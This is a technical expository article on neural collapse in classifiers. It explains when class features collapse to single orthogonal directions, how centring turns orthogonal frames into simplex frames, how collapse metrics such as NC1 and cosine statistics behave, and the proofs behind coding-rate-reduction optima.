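# Collapse of Class Features to Single, Mutually Orthogonal Directions

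## What it means for classes to collapse to orthogonal directions

A neural network that sorts inputs into classes usually has hidden layers that turn each input, such as a photograph, into a vector (a list of numbers), and a final linear layer that predicts the class from that vector. In some networks, the vectors for all inputs of one class point in nearly the same direction, and the directions for different classes are at right angles to each other. If the classes are cats, dogs and ships, the vectors for cats lie close to one line, those for dogs close to a second and those for ships close to a third, and the three lines are perpendicular, like the edges that meet in the corner of a room.

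This description combines two claims, that each class occupies a single direction and that different classes are orthogonal, meaning at right angles. Neither claim implies the other. Three classes can each occupy a single direction with 120 degrees between them, and a class can fill a plane whose vectors are all orthogonal to those of every other class.

### Features and class means

The feature of an input $x$, written $h(x)$, is the output of the last hidden layer. If that layer has $p$ units, the feature is a vector in $p$-dimensional space, with a length and a direction. The cosine of the angle between two features is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It depends only on direction, and is 1 when the features point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The final layer has one weight vector and one offset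 per class. It takes the inner product of the feature with each weight vector, adds that class's offset, and picks the class with the largest total.

Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels on the training samples. The error is the share of training samples that the network misclassifies. It can reach zero while the loss is still positive, and practitioners often train well past that point. Held-out samples come from the same distribution as the training samples but are not used to build or train the network. Their positions in feature space have to be measured separately from those of the training samples.

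The class mean $\mu_k$ is the average feature of the samples in class $k$. Subtracting the overall mean, the average over all classes, gives the centred class mean. Centring changes the angles between class means, and papers differ in which vectors they call class means. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) uses "class-means" for the centred vectors unless it specifies otherwise, so a reader who assumes the means are uncentred will misinterpret its angles.

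The activation function also affects the angles. Many networks apply ReLU, the function $\max(z, 0)$, to each number a layer produces, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, (2, −1, 0.5) becomes (2, 0, 0.5). If the last hidden layer ends in a ReLU, no feature has a negative entry.

### A point, a ray or a subspace

Point collapse is the strictest way for a class to be compact. Kini, Vakilian and colleagues (2023), in *Symmetric Neural-Collapse Representations with Supervised Contrastive Loss*, define it as $h_i = h_j$ whenever samples $i$ and $j$ have the same label. For example, all cat images would have the same feature vector, with the same length and direction.

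Directional collapse is a weaker condition than point collapse. All features of class $k$ have the form $a_i u_k$, where the unit vector $u_k$ is shared by the class and the positive length $a_i$ can differ between samples. For example, three samples with features (1, 0), (2, 0) and (5, 0) show directional collapse but not point collapse, which would require all three features to be equal. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) draws this distinction and notes that it disappears if the network scales every feature to length one, as some normalisation layers do. The paper describes directional collapse as collapse to a one-dimensional subspace, which is a full line through the origin and so includes the direction opposite to $u_k$. This makes no difference for features that come out of a ReLU, because they have no negative entries and so cannot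 point in opposite directions.

Centring preserves point collapse, since subtracting the same vector from identical features leaves them identical, but it generally breaks directional collapse. For example, subtracting (1, 1) from (1, 0), (2, 0) and (5, 0) gives (0, −1), (1, −1) and (4, −1), which point in three different directions. Whether a class lies along one direction therefore depends on the choice of origin, and the natural choice is the origin of the uncentred features.

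Classes can also be orthogonal to each other without each collapsing to a single direction. Suppose class A fills the horizontal plane of a three-dimensional feature space and class B lies on the vertical axis. Every feature of A is at right angles to every feature of B, but A contains both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which are at right angles to each other. The mean of A may not represent its features either, because (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) average to the zero vector.

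### Orthogonal frames and simplex frames

Even when each class has its own direction, the angles between the $K$ directions can vary. Two arrangements are most common in the literature.

An orthogonal frame is a set of $K$ equally long vectors, one per class, at right angles to one another, so every pairwise cosine is 0 regardless of $K$. A simplex frame, or simplex equiangular tight frame (simplex ETF), is a set of $K$ equally long vectors whose pairwise cosines all equal $-1/(K-1)$. Two such vectors point in opposite directions, three lie in a plane 120 degrees apart, and four point from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners.

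| Number of classes $K$ | Cosine in an orthogonal frame | Cosine in a simplex frame | Angle in a simplex frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 180° |
| 3 | 0 | −1/2 | 120° |
| 10 | 0 | −1/9 | about 96.4° |

If $K$ unit vectors all have the same pairwise cosine $c$, then $c$ cannot be less than $-1/(K-1)$, because the squared length of their sum, $K + K(K-1)c$, cannot be negative. The cosine reaches this minimum only when the vectors sum to zero. A simplex frame is therefore the most spread-out arrangement with equal angles between all pairs of classes. Since its vectors sum to zero, each is minus the sum of the others, so the frame fits into $K-1$ dimensions. *Neural Collapse Terminus* (2023) defines it for any space of at least $K-1$ dimensions, while Papyan and colleagues require at least $K$ because they build the frame from $K$ orthogonal vectors.

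The two frames become harder to tell apart as the number of classes grows. Their angles differ by 90 degrees with two classes, about 6 degrees with ten, and less than a tenth of a degree with a thousand. An average angle close to 90 degrees in a network with a thousand classes is therefore weak evidence for one frame over the other.

### What subtracting the mean does

An orthogonal frame becomes a simplex frame when one subtracts the mean of its vectors. Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, illustrate this with the three unit vectors of three-dimensional space, and the arithmetic is short:

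- The vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and their mean is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).
- Subtracting the mean gives (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3).
- Each new vector has squared length 4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/3.
- Each pair has inner product −2/9 − 2/9 + 1/9 = −1/3.
- The cosine is −1/3 divided by 2/3, which is −1/2, the value for a simplex frame of three vectors.

If we subtract the mean of $K$ orthogonal unit vectors from each of them, the squared length becomes $1 - 1/K$ and the inner product of any two becomes $-1/K$, so the cosine between them is $-1/(K-1)$. With three classes, for example, the angle between any two class means is 90 degrees before centring and 120 degrees after, so both descriptions can fit the same network.

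Class means that form a simplex frame after centring were not necessarily orthogonal before it. Take three class means (4, 1, 1), (1, 4, 1) and (1, 1, 4). Each has squared length 18 and each pair has inner product 9, so the cosine is 1/2 and the classes are only 60 degrees apart. Their mean is (2, 2, 2), and subtracting it leaves (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2), which is an exact simplex frame. Massion and colleagues describe this family of frames with a number $\beta$, which measures how far an orthogonal frame is shifted along its own mean. The orthogonal frame, with means 90 degrees apart, has $\beta = 0$. The simplex frame, with means 120 degrees apart when there are three classes, has $\beta = 1$. Every member of the family becomes a simplex frame after centring.

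The calculation also depends on which mean one subtracts. It works with the plain average of the class means. *Neural Collapse*, a review by Kothapalli (2022), writes the overall mean this way. The average over all samples is the same vector only when the classes are equally large. If cats outnumber ships a hundred to one, the average over samples is close to the cat direction, and subtracting it from an orthogonal frame does not give equal angles.

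### How far apart classes can be

A space of $n$ dimensions can contain at most $n$ mutually orthogonal directions. If a weighted sum of non-zero, mutually orthogonal vectors is zero, taking the inner product of that sum with any one of the vectors removes every other term, so that vector's weight must be zero. The vectors are therefore linearly independent, and at most $n$ vectors can be linearly independent in $n$ dimensions. A plane can contain two mutually orthogonal class directions but not three, although it can contain a simplex frame of three vectors.

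Classes that fill multidimensional subspaces need a larger feature space than classes that collapse to single directions, because the dimensions of mutually orthogonal subspaces add. *ReduNet* (Chan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) gives the requirement as $n \ge d_1 + \dots + d_K$, where $n$ is the dimension of the feature space and $d_k$ is the dimension of class $k$. Ten classes of twelve dimensions each need at least 120 dimensions.

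The ReLU imposes a different limit because its outputs have no negative entries, so the inner product of two features cannot be negative. Kini and colleagues use this in the form $0 \le h_i^\top h_j \le 1$ for features of length one. Non-negative features can be at most 90 degrees apart, which rules out a simplex frame among the uncentred class means and makes the orthogonal frame the widest arrangement available. Two such features are orthogonal only when no unit is active for both, so in an orthogonal frame each class has its own set of units.

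When a ReLU makes all feature entries non-negative, orthogonal class means imply that each cat's feature vector is orthogonal to each dog's. The inner product of two class means is the average of the inner products over all pairs of samples, one from each class. None of these terms can be negative, so if their average is zero, every one of them is zero. Without the ReLU, positive and negative terms can cancel, and the means may be orthogonal while many individual pairs are not. Even with the ReLU, this argument does not show that the cats' feature vectors all share one direction.

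### Two starting points in 2020

The subject grew out of two lines of work that appeared within months of each other. In August 2020 Papyan and colleagues reported a pattern in image classifiers that they had trained past zero error, and named it neural collapse. It has four parts:

1. The features of each class converge to their class mean, which is point collapse.
2. The centred class means converge to a simplex frame.
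3. The classifier's weight vectors converge to the centred class means, up to a common scale.
4. The network's decision comes down to picking the class whose mean is nearest to the feature.

Point collapse puts each class on a single direction unless its mean is zero, so neural collapse includes the strict form of the single-direction claim. It does not include orthogonality, because its second part concerns only centred means. Kothapalli states the fourth part for any new test point, but that part concerns only which class is chosen. The features of a held-out cat example can be nearer to the cat mean than to any other class mean and still be far from it.

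The other line of work began in June 2020 with *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations* (Yu, Chan and colleagues, 2020), which proposed choosing features that maximise coding rate reduction. This is the estimated number of bits per sample needed to encode all features together, minus the number needed when each class has its own code. The aim was for features of different classes to be uncorrelated and for features of the same class to share a low-dimensional subspace. Each subspace should have as many dimensions as it can without overlapping the others. In October, *Deep Networks from the Principle of Rate Reduction* (Chan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) turned the steps of that maximisation into the layers of a network. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) is organised around compression.

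The stated aim of the coding-rate work is thus to make classes orthogonal without reducing each one to a single direction. Chan and colleagues object in the 2021 paper that neural collapse discards the structure within a class. They note that colour helps to tell an apple from an orange, but so do the shape and the leaves, and a single direction per class cannot represent these features separately.

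The exception is a feature space with too few dimensions to give each class more than one, as with the simplest synthetic data. To make a Gaussian mixture on a sphere, one draws three-dimensional points from several bell-shaped clouds, one per class, and divides each point by its distance from the origin so that it lies on the unit sphere. Doing the same in two dimensions puts the points on a circle. New draws from the same clouds serve as held-out samples. If a network keeps its features in three dimensions and places three classes at right angles, each class gets exactly one line, because if one class spread over a plane, the other two would have to share the remaining line.

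## How collapse and orthogonality are measured

Measures of collapse compare features within a class, while measures of orthogonality compare features from different classes. Several common measures combine both comparisons, and papers often use the same name for different formulas. An example with six points shows what affects each measure.

Suppose class A has three features of length one, at −6, 0 and 6 degrees on a circle, and class B has three at 54, 60 and 66 degrees. A map moves A's features to −0.6, 0 and 0.6 degrees and B's to 89.4, 90 and 90.6 degrees. This reduces the angular spread of each class from 12 to 1.2 degrees and increases the angle between the class centers from 60 to 90 degrees.

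### Scatter within and between classes

The most common measure of collapse is NC1, named after the first part of neural collapse. With $K$ classes of $N$ samples each, it uses two matrices:

$$\Sigma_W = \frac{1}{KN}\sum_{k,i}(h_{k,i}-\mu_k)(h_{k,i}-\mu_k)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_B = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(\mu_k-\mu_G)(\mu_k-\mu_G)^\top$$

Here $h_{k,i}$ is the feature of sample $i$ in class $k$, and $\mu_G$ is the overall mean. The trace of $\Sigma_W$ (the sum of its diagonal entries) is the average squared distance from a feature to its class mean, and the trace of $\Sigma_B$ is the average squared distance from a class mean to the overall mean. The simplest version of NC1 is the ratio $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W)/\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_B)$. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) uses this ratio, and *The geometry of forgetting and plasticity in continual learning* (2026) writes it out as squared distances.

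Within-class scatter means little unless it is divided by a measure of the features' scale, because doubling every feature quadruples the scatter but leaves all angles unchanged. In *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss*, Han, Papyan and Donoho (2022) likewise judge the within-class "noise" relative to the size of the class means.

For the six points, the ratio takes a few lines:

- The mean of class A has length (1 + 2 cos 6°)/3 = 0.9963.
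- For features of length one, the average squared distance to the mean is 1 minus the squared length of the mean, which is 0.0073. Class B gives the same value.
- The two class means are 60 degrees apart and 0.9963 from the origin, so they are also 0.9963 from each other. Each is half that distance from the overall mean, and the square of that half is 0.248.
- The ratio is 0.0073/0.248, or 0.029.

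After the map, the within-class scatter is 0.000073 and the between-class scatter is 0.5, so their ratio is 0.00015, which is 200 times smaller than before. The narrower classes account for a factor of 100, and the wider angle between them accounts for a factor of 2. NC1 can therefore halve without any class becoming tighter.

Papyan and colleagues use a different formula, $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^\dagger)/K$. The pseudoinverse $\Sigma_B^\dagger$ inverts $\Sigma_B$ along the directions in which class means differ and is zero along all others. For the six points, the formula therefore counts only scatter along the line through the two class means, and it gives 0.011 before the map and 0.000037 after it. Kini and colleagues write the two matrices as sums instead of averages, which multiplies the value by the number of samples per class. NC1 values from different papers are comparable only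 if the papers use the same formula.

The pseudoinverse also leaves out within-class scatter in directions where the class means don't differ. Suppose one class has features (1, 5) and (1, −5), and another has (−1, 5) and (−1, −5). The class means, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), differ only horizontally, and no feature deviates from its class mean in that direction, so the original NC1 is 0. Yet the two features of each class point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.92. The simple ratio of traces is 25.

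This also happens in real networks. Xu and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Within-class scatter fell steadily in the directions that separate the class means but kept growing in the remaining directions. They also found the pseudoinverse numerically unstable, because the 999th eigenvalue of $\Sigma_B$ was about 0.002 and dividing by such small numbers inflates the result.

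Their alternative, the Variability Collapse Index, is $1 - \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_T^\dagger\Sigma_B)/\mathrm{rank}(\Sigma_B)$, where $\Sigma_T = \Sigma_W + \Sigma_B$. It is more stable, and it does not change under any invertible linear transformation of the features. This invariance suits their purpose of predicting how well a new linear classifier will work on the features. But the index does not measure orthogonality, because such a transformation can turn a 60-degree angle into a 90-degree one. For the four points above, the index is 0, as is the original NC1.

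### Cosines within a class

The most direct test of whether a class has a single direction is its smallest within-class cosine, $\min_{i,j}\cos(h_{k,i}, h_{k,j})$. In the six-point example, the map reduces the largest angle within each class from 12 degrees to 1.2 degrees, so the smallest cosine rises from 0.978 to 0.9998.

A single mislabelled image can determine the smallest cosine within a class, but it barely changes the mean. If 999 features of a class point along one axis and one feature points at right angles to them, the smallest cosine is 0, but the mean over all pairs is 0.998. Pan and Cao (2023), in *Towards Understanding Neural Collapse*, average the cosines within each class and report the lowest class average. This can reveal a class whose features are poorly aligned overall, but not a few stray samples in a well-aligned class. A low percentile, such as the cosine that 99% of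 pairs exceed, is a useful compromise.

### Cosines between classes

Orthogonality is measured by the cosine between two class means. With more than two classes, the mean absolute cosine over all pairs describes the typical pair, and the largest absolute cosine describes the pair furthest from orthogonal. The example has two classes, so there is only one cosine, which falls from 0.5 to 0.

The same statistics apply to pairs of samples from different classes. Before the map, the closest pair, at 6 and 54 degrees, has a cosine of 0.669. After the map, the largest absolute cosine is 0.021. The mean absolute cosine over the nine pairs falls from 0.496 to 0.009. Without absolute values, the mean after the map would be exactly 0, because the positive cosines of pairs slightly under 90 degrees cancel the negative cosines of pairs slightly over 90 degrees.

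Orthogonal class means do not guarantee that samples from different classes are orthogonal. For example, if one class consists of the features (1, 1) and (1, −1), and another of (1, 1) and (−1, 1), their means are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine of 0. But both classes contain (1, 1), so the largest cosine between samples from different classes is 1.

Kini and colleagues combine angles and lengths in one number, the distance to an orthogonal frame:

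$$\Delta = \left\lVert \frac{G}{\lVert G\rVert_F} - \frac{I_K}{\lVert I_K\rVert_F} \right\rVert_F$$

The matrix $G$ holds the inner products of all pairs of uncentred class means, $I_K$ is the identity matrix, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In the example, $\Delta$ falls from 0.46 to 0. But unequal lengths also raise $\Delta$. Two orthogonal class means with lengths 1 and 2 give $\Delta = 0.53$, which is higher than the value for two equally long means 60 degrees apart. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model* (2024) calls orthogonal means of unequal length a general orthogonal frame. Only separate measurements of the cosines and lengths show whether a large $\Delta$ comes from the angles.

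### Singular values and effective rank

Singular values show how many dimensions a class fills, which cosines do not show directly. If the features of a class form the columns of a matrix, the matrix's singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ describe how far the features extend along successive perpendicular directions. The class lies on a single line through the origin exactly when every singular value after the first is zero.

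The squared singular values add up to the total squared length of the features. For class A, the squared values are 1 + 2 cos² 6° = 2.978 and 2 sin² 6° = 0.022, so the first direction accounts for 99.3% of the total. After the map, the first direction accounts for 99.99%.

The effective rank summarises all the singular values as

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

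The measure is 1 for a single line and $r$ for $r$ equal singular values. For each class in the example, it falls from 1.32 to 1.05. Using squared singular values instead of $\sigma_i$ would make the starting value 1.04, so researchers need to report which they use.

Whether one subtracts the class mean first also matters. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) computes the effective rank of the scatter around each class mean. For networks trained with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, it reports averages of 22.5 with ten classes and 96.4 with a hundred. These values show that the remaining scatter spread over many directions. The paper interprets them as high within-class variance, but that does not follow, because dividing every deviation by a thousand would leave the effective rank unchanged.

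### Heat maps and histograms

A heat map shows the cosine between every pair of samples as a grid of colours, with the samples sorted by class. If each class has one direction and the classes are orthogonal, the grid has bright square blocks along the diagonal and a uniform dark background. A heat map quickly shows which classes overlap, but few readers can tell a cosine of 0 from one of −0.1 by colour. Readers also need to check the scale, because the colours don't always represent cosines. Kini and colleagues divide the inner products of class means by the largest entry, which gives cosines only if all the means have the same length.

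A histogram of the cosines shows small differences and outliers, but not which classes they come from. Within-class and between-class cosines need separate histograms because, with ten equally large classes, only about a tenth of all pairs come from the same class, and a combined histogram would hide those pairs.

The six points give the following values, rounded:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
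| Ratio of traces, $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W)/\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_B)$ | 0.029 | 0.00015 |
| Original NC1, $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^\dagger)/K$ | 0.011 | 0.000037 |
| Smallest within-class cosine | 0.978 | 0.9998 |
| Share of first direction in each class | 99.3% | 99.99% |
| Effective rank of each class | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| Cosine between class means | 0.5 | 0 |
| Largest absolute cosine between samples of different classes | 0.669 | 0.021 |
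| Mean absolute cosine between samples of different classes | 0.496 | 0.009 |
| Distance to an orthogonal frame | 0.46 | 0 |
| Cosine between centred class means | −1 | −1 |

### Centring changes which frame appears

The last row of the table does not change, although the angle between the classes grew by 30 degrees. The overall mean of two equally large classes lies halfway between their means, so the centred means always point in opposite directions. The usual measure of NC2, the second part of neural collapse, is the average of $|\cos(\mu_j-\mu_G,\, \mu_k-\mu_G) + 1/(K-1)|$ over all pairs of classes. For two equally large classes, this measure is 0 for any network whose class means differ.

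With more classes, NC2 distinguishes some arrangements, but an orthogonal frame still gets a perfect score because its centred means form a simplex frame. *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse* (2022) calls the step from orthogonal frame to simplex frame trivial and describes the orthogonal frame as more structured than the simplex frame.

NC2 alone therefore cannot establish whether the uncentred means are orthogonal, but it can when a study also reports the overall mean $\mu_G$. Suppose the centred means form a simplex frame of three or more vectors of length $c$. The uncentred means are orthogonal exactly when $\mu_G$ is at right angles to every centred mean and its squared length is $c^2/(K-1)$. For the earlier class means (4, 1, 1), (1, 4, 1) and (1, 1, 4), the required squared length is 3 but the actual value is 12, so they are not orthogonal.

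Some networks centre their own features. Pan and Cao study features that come out of batch normalisation, which subtracts each unit's mean over a batch of samples and rescales the result. Their version adds no offset afterwards, so the overall mean is zero. If the classes are equally large, the class means also sum to zero. Non-zero vectors that sum to zero cannot all be orthogonal to one another, so the class means cannot form an orthogonal frame.

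### Length and sign

Suppose a class has the two features $e$ and $3e$, where $e$ is a unit vector. Their cosine is 1 because they share a direction, but each is at distance 1 from their mean, $2e$. If a second class has features $f$ and $3f$, where $f$ is a unit vector orthogonal to $e$, the ratio of traces is 0.5. This is much worse than the 0.029 for the six points before the map, even though each class here has collapsed to a single direction and the two directions are orthogonal. Scaling every feature to length one before computing the scatter removes the discrepancy.

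Cosines don't measure whether features are equally long. *Mathematical Guarantees of Near-Optimal Cross-Entropy Loss Through Neural Collapse* (Pan, 2023) therefore describes a within-class cosine near 1 as NC1 without the requirement that features have equal lengths. Such a cosine is enough to show that a class's features collapse to a single direction, but showing that they collapse to a point also requires measuring the spread of their lengths. Raw inner products depend on both direction and length, so *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), which looks for neural collapse in language models, uses cosines to compare class means with classifier weights.

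Absolute values prevent cancellation between classes, but they also remove the difference between a vector and its opposite. Class means 60 degrees apart and class means 120 degrees apart both have an absolute cosine of 0.5, so three classes in a simplex frame, where the means are 120 degrees apart, are indistinguishable from three classes whose means are all 60 degrees apart. *Learning a Flow to Self-Supervised Representations* (2026) uses the term "sign-invariant angle" for the angle given by the absolute cosine, which is the angle between two lines and never exceeds 90 degrees.

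The same problem arises within a class. If half its features are $e$ and the other half are $-e$, every absolute cosine is 1 and the effective rank is 1, although the features point in two opposite directions. The signed cosine between features from different halves is $-1$, so signed cosines detect the split.

### The baseline for random directions

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are already close to orthogonal. The squared cosines between a unit vector and the $d$ coordinate axes sum to 1, so they average $1/d$, and a typical cosine is about $1/\sqrt{d}$. *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010) gives the precise result, which it traces to the mathematician Émile Borel, that a random angle's deviation from 90 degrees, in radians and multiplied by $\sqrt{d}$, approaches a standard normal distribution as $d$ grows. The mean absolute cosine is therefore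 about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$.

| Dimensions | Mean absolute cosine of random directions |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.26 |
| 128 | 0.07 |
| 512 | 0.035 |

Random directions in 128 dimensions typically have a mean absolute cosine of about 0.07, a value that would be strong evidence of orthogonality in three dimensions. A simplex frame of fifteen classes has nearly the same value, 1/14. Signed cosines distinguish the simplex frame from random directions, because all of them are negative in the frame and about half are positive for random directions.

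The largest cosine needs its own baseline, which depends on the number of pairs. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, derive limiting distributions for the extreme angles among many random vectors. Ten random directions form 45 pairs, and in 128 dimensions the largest absolute cosine among them is typically about 0.22. Researchers can also simulate the baseline by drawing one random vector per class.

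The baseline depends on the dimension of the subspace that the features occupy, which can be smaller than the number of units in the layer. If the features of a 128-unit layer all lie in a ten-dimensional subspace, the baseline is 0.26.

A ReLU changes the baseline much more. If one draws the entries of two long vectors from a standard normal distribution and sets the negative entries to zero, the cosine between the vectors is close to $1/\pi$, or 0.32, an angle of 71 degrees. Near-orthogonal class means are therefore much stronger evidence in a network whose features pass through a ReLU. Kini and colleagues report average cosines mostly on the order of 0.01 for such networks, with 512-dimensional features.

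Neural collapse measures can also be compared with their values in the same network before training. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) do this in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* because the measures never reach zero in practice and have different scales. They trained a small image classifier on pictures of clothing with several optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's parameters. With SignumW, NC1 ended 96% below its starting value, while NC2 ended 44% above its own. The classes had become tighter relative to the distances between them, but their centred means were arranged less like a simplex frame.

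### What a study should report

A study should give the following for training samples and, separately, for held-out samples:

- the mean, smallest and a low percentile of the signed cosines within each class
- the mean absolute and largest absolute cosine between uncentred class means, with the signed values alongside
- the same statistics for pairs of samples from different classes
- the share of the first squared singular value in each class, without subtracting the class mean
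- NC1 with its full formula, and the spread of feature lengths within each class
- the values for random directions, with a ReLU if the network has one, and for the same network before training
- for held-out samples, also their cosines with the class means of the training samples, because they could cluster tightly around a different direction

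## Proofs about the best features under coding rate reduction

Coding rate reduction is a score for a set of features with known class labels, and several papers prove which features maximise it. Most of these proofs treat the features as free variables, so they describe the best arrangement whether or not a particular network can produce it.

### The coding rate and its reduction

Let the columns of a matrix $Z$ be $m$ features with $n$ entries each. Their coding rate is

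$$R(Z) = \frac{1}{2}\ln\det\Big(I + \frac{n}{m\varepsilon^2}\,ZZ^\top\Big).$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and the precision $\varepsilon$ is the error one accepts when reconstructing a feature from its code. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ of $ZZ^\top/m$ are the mean squared extents of the features along $n$ perpendicular directions. In terms of these, the rate is

$$R(Z) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\Big(1+\frac{n\lambda_i}{\varepsilon^2}\Big).$$

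A direction in which the features have no extent adds nothing to the coding rate. Along a direction where they extend far beyond the accepted error, doubling the extent adds about $\ln 2$ nats, or one bit. A nat is the unit given by the natural logarithm and equals about 1.44 bits.

If class $k$ has $m_k$ features, which form the matrix $Z_k$, the rate for encoding each class separately is the weighted average

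$$R_c(Z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{m_k}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{2}\ln\det\Big(I+\frac{n}{m_k\varepsilon^2}\,Z_kZ_k^\top\Big).$$

The coding rate reduction, $\Delta R = R - R_c$, is large when the features as a whole spread widely but each class is compact. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $Z_kZ_k^\top/m_k$ is the same for every class, in which case knowing the class does not help encode the features.

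The proofs below are about the formula for $R$, which only approximates the smallest possible number of bits. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared the formula with the exact rate for Gaussian data in *A Simple but Accurate Approximation for Multivariate Gaussian Rate-Distortion Function* and found it accurate only when the accepted error is close to zero.

### Why feature lengths must be fixed

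Longer features give a larger reduction even if no angle changes. Consider an example with two equally large classes in a plane, each with a single direction, and a precision of 0.1. If the features have length one and the classes are at right angles, the reduction is 1.96. If the features have length two and the classes are only 60 degrees apart, it is 2.51. Without a limit on length, a network could increase the reduction indefinitely by scaling up its features.

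Chan and colleagues normalize features in two ways. The first scales every feature to length one. The second fixes only the total squared length of each class, $\lVert Z_k\rVert_F^2 = m_k$, so the average squared length is one but individual lengths can differ. Their main theorem uses the second, so it cannot establish point collapse.

### Two classes in a plane

Suppose two equally large classes in a plane each have a single direction, all features have length one, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Then $n/\varepsilon^2 = 200$, and the calculation for an angle $\theta$ between the classes is short:

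- Each class extends along one direction with mean squared extent 1, so $R_c = \tfrac12\ln 201 = 2.65$ at every angle.
- For both classes together, the eigenvalues are $(1+\cos\theta)/2$ and $(1-\cos\theta)/2$.
- The rate of the whole is therefore $R = \tfrac12\ln\big(101^2 - 100^2\cos^2\theta\big)$.

| Angle between the classes | $\Delta R$ |
|---|---|
| 0° | 0 |
| 30° | 1.30 |
| 60° | 1.82 |
| 80° | 1.95 |
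| 90° | 1.96 |

The coding rate reduction is largest when classes are 90 degrees apart, but it changes little near that angle. Classes 80 degrees apart have a reduction within one percent of the maximum, so a reduction close to the maximum does not show that the angle is close to 90 degrees.

Stray samples lower the coding rate reduction much more. If the two directions are at right angles but one sample in a hundred from each class lies on the other class's direction, the reduction falls from 1.96 to 1.42. Each class then extends slightly along a second direction, which adds a lot to the class's coding rate at high precision.

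The table assumes that each class has a single direction. Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, prove that this is the best arrangement among all features of length one in the plane. For two equally large classes, they show that

$$\Delta R \le \ln(1 + a/2) - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+a), \qquad a = 2/\varepsilon^2,$$

with equality only when each class lies on one line and the two lines are at right angles. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the bound is 1.96, as in the table.

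Two facts about determinants explain the result. The coding rate of all the features together is largest when they extend equally in all directions, and the coding rate of a class is smallest when its features lie on one line. Putting the two classes on perpendicular lines achieves both. The same reasoning applies to $K$ equally large classes in $K$ dimensions, where the best arrangement is one line per class with all lines at right angles.

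These results show that the features of each class lie on a line, but not that they all point the same way along it. Replacing a feature by its negative leaves $ZZ^\top$ unchanged, so a class split between $e$ and $-e$ has the same coding rate reduction as a class whose features all equal $e$. For the same reason, two classes that point in opposite directions have a reduction of zero, although a linear classifier separates them perfectly. Neither case can occur when the features are outputs of a ReLU, because those are never negative.

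### The ReduNet theorem

With more dimensions available, a class can occupy a subspace instead of a line. The theorem of Chan and colleagues covers this case. It sets a maximum dimension $d_k$ for each class, fixes the total squared length of the class at $m_k$, and has two conditions:

1. The feature space has room for all classes at their maximum dimensions, $n \ge d_1 + \dots + d_K$.
2. The precision is fine enough, $\varepsilon^4 < \dfrac{m_k}{m}\cdot\dfrac{n^2}{d_k^2}$ for every class $k$.

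The theorem states that whenever the features maximize the coding rate reduction, the classes are mutually orthogonal and the features of class $k$ span exactly $d_k$ dimensions. Either all $d_k$ singular values of $Z_k$ are equal, or all but the smallest are. When they are all equal, each is $\sqrt{m_k/d_k}$. The theorem's statement omits the square root, but the proof includes it.

The theorem assumes the maximum dimensions and gives no method for choosing them. Chan and colleagues note that finding the true dimension of a class is hard, and suggest setting $d_k$ by experiment. With two classes in a plane, the first condition allows only $d_1 = d_2 = 1$, so the theorem assumes that each class lies on one line. Zhou and colleagues prove their result without this assumption. The theorem does not apply to three classes in a plane, because they violate the first condition.

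### How the proof works

The first half of the proof establishes orthogonality. It uses an upper bound on the reduction that Yu and colleagues had already published:

$$\Delta R(Z) \le \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\frac{1}{2}\ln\det\Big(I+\frac{n}{m\varepsilon^2}Z_kZ_k^\top\Big)-\frac{m_k}{2m}\ln\det\Big(I+\frac{n}{m_k\varepsilon^2}Z_kZ_k^\top\Big)\right].$$

The two sides are equal exactly when all classes are mutually orthogonal. Each term on the right depends only on the singular values of one class, so rotating a class does not change the bound. If any two classes are not orthogonal, the reduction is below the bound. Because the space has enough room, one can then rotate the classes into mutually orthogonal subspaces, which raises the reduction to the bound. The best arrangement must therefore have mutually orthogonal classes.

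The second half concerns how a class should divide its squared length among its $d_k$ dimensions. A dimension that receives squared length $x$ contributes to the score in proportion to a function $f(x)$ with slope

$$f'(x) = \frac{n^2x\,(m-m_k)}{(nx+m\varepsilon^2)(nx+m_k\varepsilon^2)}.$$

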